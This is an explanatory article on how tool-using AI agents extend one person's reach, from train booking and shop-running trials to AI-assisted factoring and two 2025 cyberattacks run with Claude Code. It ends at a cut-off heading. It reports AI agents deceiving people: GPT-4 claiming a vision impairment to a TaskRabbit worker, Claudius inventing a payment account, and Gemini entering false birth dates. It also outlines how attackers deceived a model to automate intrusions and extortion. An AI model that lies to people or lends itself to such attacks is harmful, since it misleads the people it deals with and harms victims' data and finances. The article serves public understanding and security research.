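# How AI Agents with Access to Tools Extend What One Person Can Do, Including in Cyberattacks

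## How tools, web access and payments turn a chatbot into an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which on its own takes in and produces text. When it is connected to a search engine, a command line, a web browser or a bank card, it can look up a timetable, rewrite a program, log in to an account or buy a ticket. An agent's operator is the person who gives it its goal and receives the results.

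Agents have spread because they let one person do work that used to take several. Programmers use them to write and test software, and companies use them to answer customers and issue refunds. The same abilities help people break into computer networks, and since 2025 AI companies have published accounts of attacks in which an agent did much of the work. This gain is usually called uplift, meaning how much more someone achieves with AI than without it, in the speed, scale or difficulty of the work.

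Definitions of an agent differ in their details. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, emphasises independent action towards complex goals under limited human oversight. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes agents from workflows. A programmer writes the sequence of steps in a workflow in advance, while in an agent the model picks each step as it goes. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

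### The loop

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's documentation for programmers. A second piece of software does the running. This is the scaffold (engineers also call it a harness), which carries out the model's requests, keeps its notes and starts its next step. The two take turns:

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of available tools with a description of each, and any useful context, such as earlier messages.
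2. The model produces either a final message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The scaffold runs the call. It might open a web page, search a database or execute a command.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the end of the text so far and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model takes in the result and produces its next tool call, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final message instead.

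*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A coding agent writes and runs software, and one request can set off hundreds of tool calls before the agent returns control to the user. Its final message may be a single line, because its main output is the files it has changed.

The drawback of step 4 is that the scaffold has to send the conversation again with each call, because the model retains nothing between calls, and the conversation keeps growing. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. Bolin explains that once a Codex session exceeds a set length, the software replaces the long record with a shorter one and continues from there. Some detail can be lost.

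The loop is useful because the agent sees the results of its actions. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a user who asks for a bug fix in a login module. The agent may read several files, run the existing tests to see which fail, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a formatting error and test once more. A chatbot could suggest the same edit, but the user would have to test it and report any failure.

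### What each tool adds

Web search gives a model facts from after its training, such as today's prices. With a browser, an agent can also fill in forms and press buttons. Most websites are designed for a person with a mouse, so a browser lets the agent use pages that software can't use any other way.

The most general tool is probably the command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions to a computer. An agent can use it to run almost any installed program. If no suitable program exists, the agent can write one, run it and read the error messages. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of successful runs with standard tools for the command line, file editing, memory, the desktop and the browser. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

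Some of these actions only read information, while others change something. Willison (2025), in *Agents*, credits this distinction to the engineer Chip Huyen, who compares read-only actions to sensors and write actions to a machine's moving parts. A mistaken search wastes a few seconds, but a mistaken write action can delete a folder or send a letter to the wrong person.

An agent's write actions can have greater consequences when it holds credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove the right to use a system. The agent can then act inside someone's account, and the bank or employer generally sees only the account holder. One common kind of credential is the API key, a secret code that lets software use a paid service, including an AI model, on the key owner's account. Anyone who has the key can run up the owner's bill. Direct means of payment let an agent buy goods, computing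 time or another person's labour, and several companies have written payment protocols for agents.

An agent can work on longer projects if it keeps a file of what it has tried, what failed and what remains. It can then stop and resume days later, or carry on after its context window has filled up. An agent can also divide work among subagents. In the arrangement that Anthropic's guide calls orchestrator and workers, one model splits a task into parts, gives each part to another copy of itself or to a different model, and combines the results. A single instruction from the operator may therefore start ten lines of work at once.

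### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

Tools come from many makers, and each tool used to need a separate connector for each AI application. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a single open standard to replace these connectors. The protocol (MCP) defines the format of messages between a host and a server. The host is the application the user has open, and it contains a small component, called a client, that connects to the server. The server is a program that offers tools for the model to call, documents and data for it to read, and ready-made prompts. If someone writes an MCP server for a hotel's booking system, any application that follows the protocol can connect to that system.

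The messages are simple. A sample call in the July 2026 release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) contains the name of a tool, "search", one input, "otters", the protocol version and the identity of the sender. Adoption has been fast. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts more than 950 servers in Claude's own directory and over 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year. The upward trend is clear enough, although downloads overstate the number of people using the kits because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly.

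The Model Context Protocol (MCP) relies on developers to build in safeguards. Its specification instructs hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before any tool runs, but adds that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. As a result, Bolin points out, the restrictions that Codex places on its own command-line tool do not extend to tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own. The July 2026 revision made it easier to consult the user by letting a server answer a call with a question, after which the application repeats the call with the user's answer attached. An executive at the database company Supabase said its tools would use this before creating a project that costs money and before running a query that would delete data.

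### Booking a train, and where authority passes

Suppose a user in Leeds asks an agent to book a trip to Bristol that arrives by noon on Friday and costs under £90. The agent finds in its stored notes that the user has a railcard. It searches the timetable, rules out trains that arrive too late, opens a ticket seller's website and compares fares. The best match is a non-refundable ticket for £84. A flexible ticket on the same train costs £112.

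So far the agent has only read things, and the user could close the window without losing anything. But the agent has already made some judgements for the user. It chose which site to search and which trains to leave out, and the user never sees the ones it left out.

The user hands authority to the agent when it logs in to the ticket seller with the user's credentials, because the seller then treats its clicks as the user's own. The user hands over more at payment, because the £84 fare is non-refundable and the instruction set a price limit but did not mention refunds. If the scaffold pauses before paying to show the train, the fare and the terms, the user makes the decision and the agent has done only the preparatory work. A user who has already allowed any purchase under £90 made the decision earlier, without knowing which ticket the agent would buy. After paying, the agent saves the ticket,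 adds the journey to the calendar and reports back.

Both versions use the same model and tools but differ in autonomy, meaning how much of a task an agent carries out without a human decision. Here, one setting in the scaffold determines the level of autonomy. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) grades autonomy from level 0, a single reply to a single request, through level 2, where a system uses tools in a preset order, to level 4, where it plans, acts and learns continuously. The survey rates the security risk higher at each level because behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit. A booking under standing permission falls around level 3.

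### Why small error rates matter

A train booking takes perhaps a dozen steps. Over hundreds of steps, small error rates add up. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then all *n* of them succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, 50 steps all succeed about 61% of the time. At 99.9% they all succeed about 95% of the time. Seen from the other end, an agent at 99% has even odds of a flawless run at 69 steps, and an agent at 99.9% has them at about 690. (The evaluation group METR reports its results in a similar form, as the length of task that a model completes half the time.)

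This calculation treats every error as fatal, which is too harsh on an agent that checks its own work. Suppose the agent notices a share *d* of its failed steps and gets one more try at each, with the same odds as before. The chance of getting through a step then rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*. For a task of 50 steps, the chance that all succeed becomes:

| Success per step | No errors noticed | Half noticed and retried | Nine in ten noticed and retried |
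|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 26% | 70% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

An agent that is 99% reliable and catches nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable and catches none. This partly explains why coding agents became useful early. Software comes with tests, and a failed test shows the agent that something is wrong. Anthropic's guide makes the same point about feedback but still recommends human review, because code can pass every test and not fit the larger system. Willison describes coding agents as brute-force tools that can often reach a solution through repeated attempts if they have a clear goal and a way to measure progress.

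Retrying doesn't fix every error. If an agent buys a valid ticket for the wrong Friday, no test will fail to reveal the mistake, and buying another ticket doesn't refund the first. Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstood the goal at step 2 will probably misunderstand it on every retry. Gardhouse and colleagues describe agents that do some tasks competently and fail unpredictably at others, a pattern that an average of 99% hides. Changing the tool sometimes helps. Anthropic's engineers found that their coding agent confused file locations after moving between folders, so they changed the tool to require the full path every time, and the mistakes stopped.

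A low success rate matters less when an operator needs only one success out of many attempts. An action that works 2% of the time is useless as a step in a chain, but 100 independent attempts at it produce at least one success about 87% of the time. Those odds are good enough for a person sending out job applications, or for a burglar who doesn't care which house he breaks into.

### From WebGPT to coding agents

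*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) described the first well-known system in which a language model controlled a browser. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser, with about 6,000 human demonstrations and about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote, for at most 100 actions, and its only memory of earlier steps was a short summary. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the demonstrators 56% of the time. The team gave it no way to fill in forms, noting that a model with that ability could edit Wikipedia to create a respectable source for its own answer. They considered the danger from WebGPT itself very low, but argued that the burden of proving safety before granting web access should grow with a model's capabilities.

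*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) had a Google model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. This method beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points on a text game about household chores and by 10 points on a simulated online shop. On questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia articles, it scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning without lookup. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures examined for pure reasoning and none of those examined for ReAct, but with ReAct the model often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. The researchers stopped runs after five or seven steps because more steps did not help.

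It is not certain why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) retested it and found that OpenAI's GPT models did better when the reasoning was not interleaved with the actions, and did as well or better when the guidance in the examples was weak or irrelevant. Even so, every current agent alternates between taking an action and reading the result.

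A model can also learn for itself when a tool would help. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a small model insert trial calls to a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system into ordinary text. They ran the calls, kept only those whose results made the next words easier to predict by a set margin, and trained the model on the text with those calls included. On tests of factual recall, the trained model beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times its size. It could make only one call per input, a limit meant to keep it from calling tools endlessly without answering.

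Tools reached the public the next month. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced add-ons that let ChatGPT look up current information, run computations and use outside services. Business Today (2023) listed the travel companies Expedia and KAYAK and the grocery service Instacart among the first partners. A week later the developer Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT, which connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to other software so that it could pursue a goal by itself. Fortune (2023) quoted an investor who thought autonomous agents were still in their "early days". In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of computer use, which lets a model read pictures of a screen and control the mouse and keyboard. Coding agents for general use followed in 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Code in February and OpenAI's Codex CLI in April.

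Most of the early restrictions no longer apply. WebGPT could take at most 100 actions and Toolformer only one, while a coding agent now makes hundreds of tool calls for one request. WebGPT was barred from filling in forms as a precaution, but agents now do this routinely with browser tools. Models also learn to use tools in training instead of from a few examples in the prompt, so the repetitive loops of 2022 are a poor guide to what agents do today.

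### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into an organisation's computers is another long task made of many small steps, most of them done at a keyboard. Two sources divide it into broadly the same stages: Koch's *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), a synthesis of public evidence, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an account of an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

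An attacker first chooses a target, then studies what systems it runs, who works there and which machines face the internet. Specialists call this reconnaissance. To get in, the attacker may use stolen credentials or trick an employee into giving some away, which is the purpose of phishing emails. The attacker may also use a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that can be abused. The code or procedure that abuses it is called an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Attackers can often do without zero-days. Koch cites industry reports in which stolen credentials and vulnerabilities of all kinds are the most common ways in, and in which 81% of intrusions directed by a live human attacker involved no malicious software.

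An attacker who breaks in usually starts with access to one machine or one ordinary account. To widen this access, the attacker looks for more credentials and for accounts with greater rights, and may also leave a hidden way back in. The attacker then finds valuable data and copies it out, which is called exfiltration. A spy reads the data, a thief sells it, and an extortionist threatens to publish it or locks the victim out of the originals.

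Many steps in an intrusion suit the agent loop because they give quick feedback, which makes retrying effective. A login either works or fails, and a program either runs or returns an error. Other steps don't give this feedback. For example, an intruder can't tell from the screen whether a document is valuable or whether someone on the victim's security team has started to watch.

### Six limits on what one person can do

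Long before AI, a lack of skill, labour, time, money or access held people back in lawful work and in crime, as did the risk of being caught. An agent may ease one of these limits without easing the others. Koch uses the term "attack compression" for a fall in the time, skill, cost or coordination that an intrusion requires. The idea is useful, though the paper draws on reports by agencies and security companies and contains no measurements of its own.

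Skill means knowing how to do a task and being able to tell whether it worked. Agents supply much of the know-how by writing code, recalling commands and interpreting error messages that would stop a beginner. The ability to judge results is harder to get from an agent, since a novice may not recognise a wrong one. Koch expects most petty criminals to gain through packaged services built by others, without becoming experts. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks, but the group in the case it described had state backing, so the case is weak evidence about beginners.

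Labour is the amount of work, and time is how soon it has to be finished. Saving one often saves the other, but not always. Ten subagents reading ten thousand documents save labour even if nobody is in a hurry. Speed matters in its own right after a software maker publishes a repair, because attackers then know where the flaw was and can race to exploit it against customers who have not yet installed the repair. According to Koch, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks.

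Running an agent costs money, in addition to whatever the agent buys. Long runs cost more than short answers because the model processes a growing record at each step, although providers reduce the expense by reusing earlier computation. The cost is best compared with the wages of the people who would otherwise do the work. Someone using a stolen API key pays neither those wages nor the cost of running the model.

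Access is the ability to enter or use things such as accounts, private data, buildings, equipment and the AI model itself, with or without permission. A lawful operator normally has to give the agent access. However well it reasons, it cannot book a train without a login and a card. An intruder spends most of their labour on gaining access, so an agent that eases the limits on skill and labour may also ease the limit on access. Koch still lists access among the things advanced attacks depend on, along with context, tooling and the operator's judgement.

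Using an agent can increase an attacker's risk of being caught. Hacking leaves traces on the victim's machines, and an attacker who uses a commercial model also leaves a record with the company that runs it. Anthropic says it detected the espionage campaign, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts as it identified them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, which leaves no such record with the model's maker.

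## What agents do for lawful users: running a shop, making payments and breaking a factoring record

Running a small shop takes little specialist skill but a lot of routine work. Someone has to find suppliers, set prices, answer customers and avoid running out of money. In spring 2025, Anthropic gave this work to one of its models for about a month, in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety.

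### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius could search the web for products, write emails, keep notes, message customers on Slack and change prices at the checkout. It chose what to stock and could go beyond snacks and drinks. It had a starting balance and was told in its instructions that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero.

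The model could do less by itself than this list suggests. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model. Every order therefore had to go through a person before it could reach a real supplier. Andon Labs staff also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

The shop lost money. Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused orders for harmful items, but its commercial judgement was poor. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others followed, it quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. The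 shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Customers could talk Claudius into discounts, and it did not reliably learn from this. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On 31 March, it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this episode.

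Few of these mistakes produce an error message. A checkout accepts a price below cost, so Claudius had no equivalent of the failed tests that coding agents use to correct their work.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a second phase, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs supplied some of the missing feedback. Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5) could always see what the shop had paid for each item. They also had a browser for comparing suppliers, a system for tracking customers and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were realistic. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

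It is hard to say how much of this came from better models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions over the same months, and its staff had begun to tire of haggling.

Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius giving discounts so freely, but this helped little. Discounts fell by about 80%, yet the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared the same blind spots, which would make the second agent a weak check on the first.

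The agents still needed people to carry boxes and to get them out of trouble. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans this. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

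### A shop with staff, and fifteen businesses in three days

Andon Labs later gave an agent most of that authority. By April 2026 the company had opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card.

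KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes early trouble with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) takes its title from one of those orders. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely. The shop had made no profit by August, and in September Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that it was still losing money but that its employees were content.

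Hiring went better than trading. Andon Labs also uses agents to run a café, where, Fortune reports, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help. Managing people over months was harder. One of Luna's workers came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its notes for the policy. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

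The newest trial, for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used much stronger models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each devised and ran five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The businesses opened on 30 November 2026, and 77 hours later all 15 had lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, about 18% of their capital, not counting the cost of running the models.

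Fable made 11 of the sales. Its best-earning business printed funeral programmes at short notice and took $338 from two customers, but it also made the largest loss of the 15, at $503. Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, by spending little on advertising and selling nothing. It turned away customers it could have served.

Few human founders make a profit in their first three days either, so a fairer comparison is the share of ad clicks that led to a purchase, which was 1.7% for Fable and about 4% for a typical business run by people. Andon Labs still had 15 businesses open to the public within days, each with its own website and advertising, for less than $3,000 plus computing costs. The agents saved a great deal of labour but were poor at predicting what people would buy.

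### Who approves an agent's payments

These agents had different kinds of permission to spend. Claudius had no means of payment, so a person had to approve every purchase, while Luna had a card. A spending limit can also be just an instruction. In Anthropic's *project deal* (2026), Claude agents traded second-hand goods on behalf of Anthropic staff, and one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls because its user had allowed it to buy itself a single present for under $5. Unlike a limit set by the bank, an instruction like this works only while the model follows it, so it can fail if the model gets confused.

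Payment rules developed around people making their own purchases, and an online seller can't easily tell whether an agent's user wanted a purchase. Three protocols published in 2025 address this problem in different ways.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user allowed. A user who is present sees the final basket and signs for those goods at that price, while one who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit, an expiry date or a requirement that the purchase be refundable. The traveller from Leeds could have ruled out the non-refundable ticket this way. Existing rules for disputed payments still decide who bears a loss, and the signed mandates serve as evidence of who made the mistake.

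OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month, along with a feature for buying from American Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. The user confirms each purchase. ChatGPT then sends the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time, so a thief could do little with it. The seller remains the legal party to the sale and handles refunds and disputed charges, as with other online orders.

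Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, designed x402 for payments between programs. The name comes from the web status code 402, which means "payment required". When a program requests a paid service, the server returns this code and a price. The program then resends its request with a signed payment attached, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. No step requires a person's approval. The wallet's owner can limit spending by setting rules in the wallet software or by keeping little money in the wallet. Completed payments are final, so the payer bears any loss unless the seller agrees to a refund.

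A long list of partners does not show that many people shop this way. In March 2026 OpenAI stepped back from checkout inside ChatGPT, let sellers use their own checkouts and concentrated on helping users find products. When Andon Labs equipped its 15 businesses in November 2026, it gave them a bank account and a debit card, as any small company would have. An agent that can use a browser can already fill in an ordinary payment form, so the protocols mainly add proof of what the user approved.

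### The factoring records of 2020 and 2026

A shopkeeper may wait weeks to learn whether a decision was good, but anyone can check the answer to a factoring problem at once. Factoring a large number means finding smaller numbers that multiply to give it, so checking an answer takes only multiplication. The encryption system RSA depends on factoring being much harder than multiplying. Its public keys contain the product of two secret prime numbers, and someone who recovers the primes can read the encrypted messages. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge, and the largest one factored so far helps people judge how large a key has to be.

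The factoring record from February 2020 was RSA-250, a number with 250 digits (829 bits). A team of six, including Boudot and Gaudry, factored it using CADO-NFS, free software for the number field sieve, the fastest known method for ordinary computers. *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field* (2021) describes the team's previous record, which SciTechDaily reports was set only months earlier. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, puts the work for RSA-250 at about 2,700 core-years, the equivalent of one processor core running for that long. Tens of thousands of machines around the world shared the work over a few months.

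The record then fell twice in 16 days. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 896 bits. In *RSA-896* (2026), Weis gives the two primes and writes that he found them "with Claude".

Early reports disagreed about whether Lu had used AI. He joked that he had used pencil and paper, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* concluded that he had seemingly used no AI, though neither he nor Cognition had answered its questions. kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits AI agents and GPUs, the chips that do many simple calculations at once and that AI companies own in large numbers. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896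 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, gives the fullest account. For both numbers, a coding agent adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, using machines that would otherwise have been idle. Lu's agent was Devin, which Cognition makes.

| | RSA-250 (2020) | RSA-260 (2026) | RSA-896 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 829 bits | 862 bits | 896 bits |
| People | Six researchers | Eric Lu | Stephen Weis |
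| AI agent | None | Devin | Claude |
| Hardware | Tens of thousands of machines | Idle GPUs | Idle GPUs |
| Expected work, with RSA-250 as 1 | 1 | About 3 | About 7 |

The 3 in the last row is an estimate that Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, gave to Scientific American. The 7 comes from the textbook formula for the number field sieve, in which the work needed to factor a number *N* grows roughly as

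exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

The formula ignores differences in hardware and programming, but it gives a similar figure to Thomé's for RSA-260 (2.6). On 2020 processors, RSA-896 would have taken about 18,000 core-years. That work still had to be done, but the agents made it practical to do on faster chips, which would otherwise have required specialists in both factoring software and GPU programming. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, describes the 2026 results as faster engineering, not a mathematical break.

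One person with an agent therefore did what had recently taken a team. But neither man was a beginner. Lu had found a factor of another very large number in 2019, and Weis is a researcher at an AI company, so the records are better evidence that agents save experts work than that they replace expertise. Both men also worked for companies with many GPUs, and most people can't borrow that kind of hardware for a hobby.

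By the same formula, a 1024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896. Some old systems still use 1024-bit keys, and Weis thinks many organisations with data centres full of GPUs could factor them. The 2048-bit keys now in general use are about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896, too hard for any amount of idle hardware.

Agents may also reduce the computing that an attack needs. In November 2026, Kovacs reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found a way to factor 1024-bit keys with less computing and had also reduced the computing needed to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against both attacks.

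### What the power to pay would add for a criminal

Lu and Weis already had machines available. Most people would have to rent them, and an agent with a means of payment can do that for them. A criminal could use such an agent to pay for servers, web addresses, phone numbers and access to AI models. This would save the most time in schemes that need many small purchases, each with its own account and renewal date. The agent could also buy physical goods and hire people for tasks that need human hands or a human face.

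Luna and the café's agent recruited people, but an agent can also mislead the people it hires. In a test that OpenAI described in its 2023 report on GPT-4, the model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers had set up the test and helped the model, so the result is weak evidence of what it could have done alone.

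Anthropic warned in its first report on Project Vend that people who want to finance harmful activities could use an agent's business skills to raise money. The losses of November 2026 make this less pressing where the money would come from honest trade, since the strongest public models could not yet earn back their advertising costs. Those losses are weaker evidence about fraud, because a fraudulent seller never has to deliver anything.

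There appears to be no well-documented public case of a criminal's agent renting services, buying goods or hiring people on its own initiative. The known examples come from lawful businesses and experiments. Criminals pay for servers and AI models, and some use stolen API keys to avoid paying, but a person can arrange this by hand in a few minutes.

Proving identity is a larger obstacle than making the payment. Banks and many online services ask customers to identify themselves, and an agent has no legal identity, so Andon Labs had to sign Luna's lease and employ its staff. A criminal would have to supply a false or stolen identity, or find sellers who don't ask for one, and each payment would leave another record for investigators. Models handle identity checks differently. In the trial of 15 businesses, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable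 5.2 refused to enter a false one.

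## Two attacks of 2025: one extortionist and one state-backed team

In 2025 Anthropic published accounts of two attacks in which Claude Code, its coding agent, worked inside other people's networks. A lone extortionist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, ran the first. The second was an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, a group that the company attributes to the Chinese state. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it catches misusing AI. Using an agent this way was new. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, recalled in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that attackers were still copying and pasting from a chatbot in March 2025.

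### One extortionist and 17 organisations

The operator of GTG-2002 broke into networks, copied private data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) counts at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. It is unclear how many lost data. The report describes the 17 as "potentially" affected, while a shorter summary, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), describes them as targets. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months and that Klein thought one person outside the United States was behind it.

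Claude Code took part at every stage. It scanned thousands of the gateways employees use to log in remotely and sorted the results by country and type. During break-ins, it identified the most important machines, collected credentials and advised the operator on how to gain more access privileges. When security software blocked the operator's programs, Claude Code wrote altered versions. It then extracted and organised files that included bank details, patient records, US social security numbers and documents covered by arms export controls.

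This operator did not encrypt victims' files, as ransomware gangs usually do. The agent read stolen financial records to suggest a ransom for each victim, and drafted notes that quoted the victim's own figures. It also listed other ways to profit, such as selling the data or blackmailing people named in it. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, and gave victims two or three days to pay.

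It is unclear how many victims paid, so it is hard to tell how well the agent priced the ransoms.

The person chose the crime, wrote standing instructions with preferred methods and priorities, and sent the agent from one victim to the next. According to Anthropic, the agent decided how best to get into each network, which data to take and how to word the demands. Klein told The Verge, in an interview that OODA Loop quotes, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". By November Anthropic was describing the agent's role more modestly, writing that people had remained "very much in the loop" and had directed the operation. Both descriptions could fit a person who gave frequent directions and an agent that carried them out, but that is less autonomy than "end-to-end" implies.

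The operator was probably experienced. Anthropic calls the person sophisticated, and Klein told The Verge that a sophisticated attacker can now do alone what used to take a team. AI therefore mainly saved the operator labour and time. Little other public evidence is available, since the victims are unnamed and the ransom notes in Anthropic's report are simulations that its staff wrote after studying the real files.

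Anthropic identified the operation in June 2025 but did not explain how in either of its August reports. The company banned the operator's accounts, began building a classifier (an automated screening program) for this kind of activity, and passed technical details to partners and authorities. The bans cut off the operator's agent, but the operator could still use the stolen data to demand money.

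### A state-backed group and its 30 targets

GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports no more than four, none of them against the US government.

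For the campaign, the group built its own scaffold, which ran several copies of Claude Code as subagents and connected them, through the Model Context Protocol, to security-testing software that anyone can download. The scaffold also kept records so that work could resume days later. The group deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Once a person had entered a target, the agents could start, often working on several targets at once.

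| Stage | What the agents did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed hundreds of services | Whether to go on to a break-in |
| Break-in | Found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them | Whether to use an exploit |
| Widening access | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use the credentials, and on which sensitive systems |
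| Exfiltration | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to copy out and keep |
| Record-keeping | Wrote up each step of the attack | Whether to pass the access to other teams |

Anthropic reports that in one break-in the agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, and that in one database search the agents worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The company estimates that each campaign had perhaps four to six critical decision points. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that at these points the person would tell Claude to continue or stop, or ask whether it was sure.

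Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified about the case to Congress under oath in December 2025. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said that an automated system flagged the campaign and that the company detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. When a congressman asked why it had taken so long, Graham replied that the group had put great resources into hiding its activity.

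### What the 80 to 90% counts

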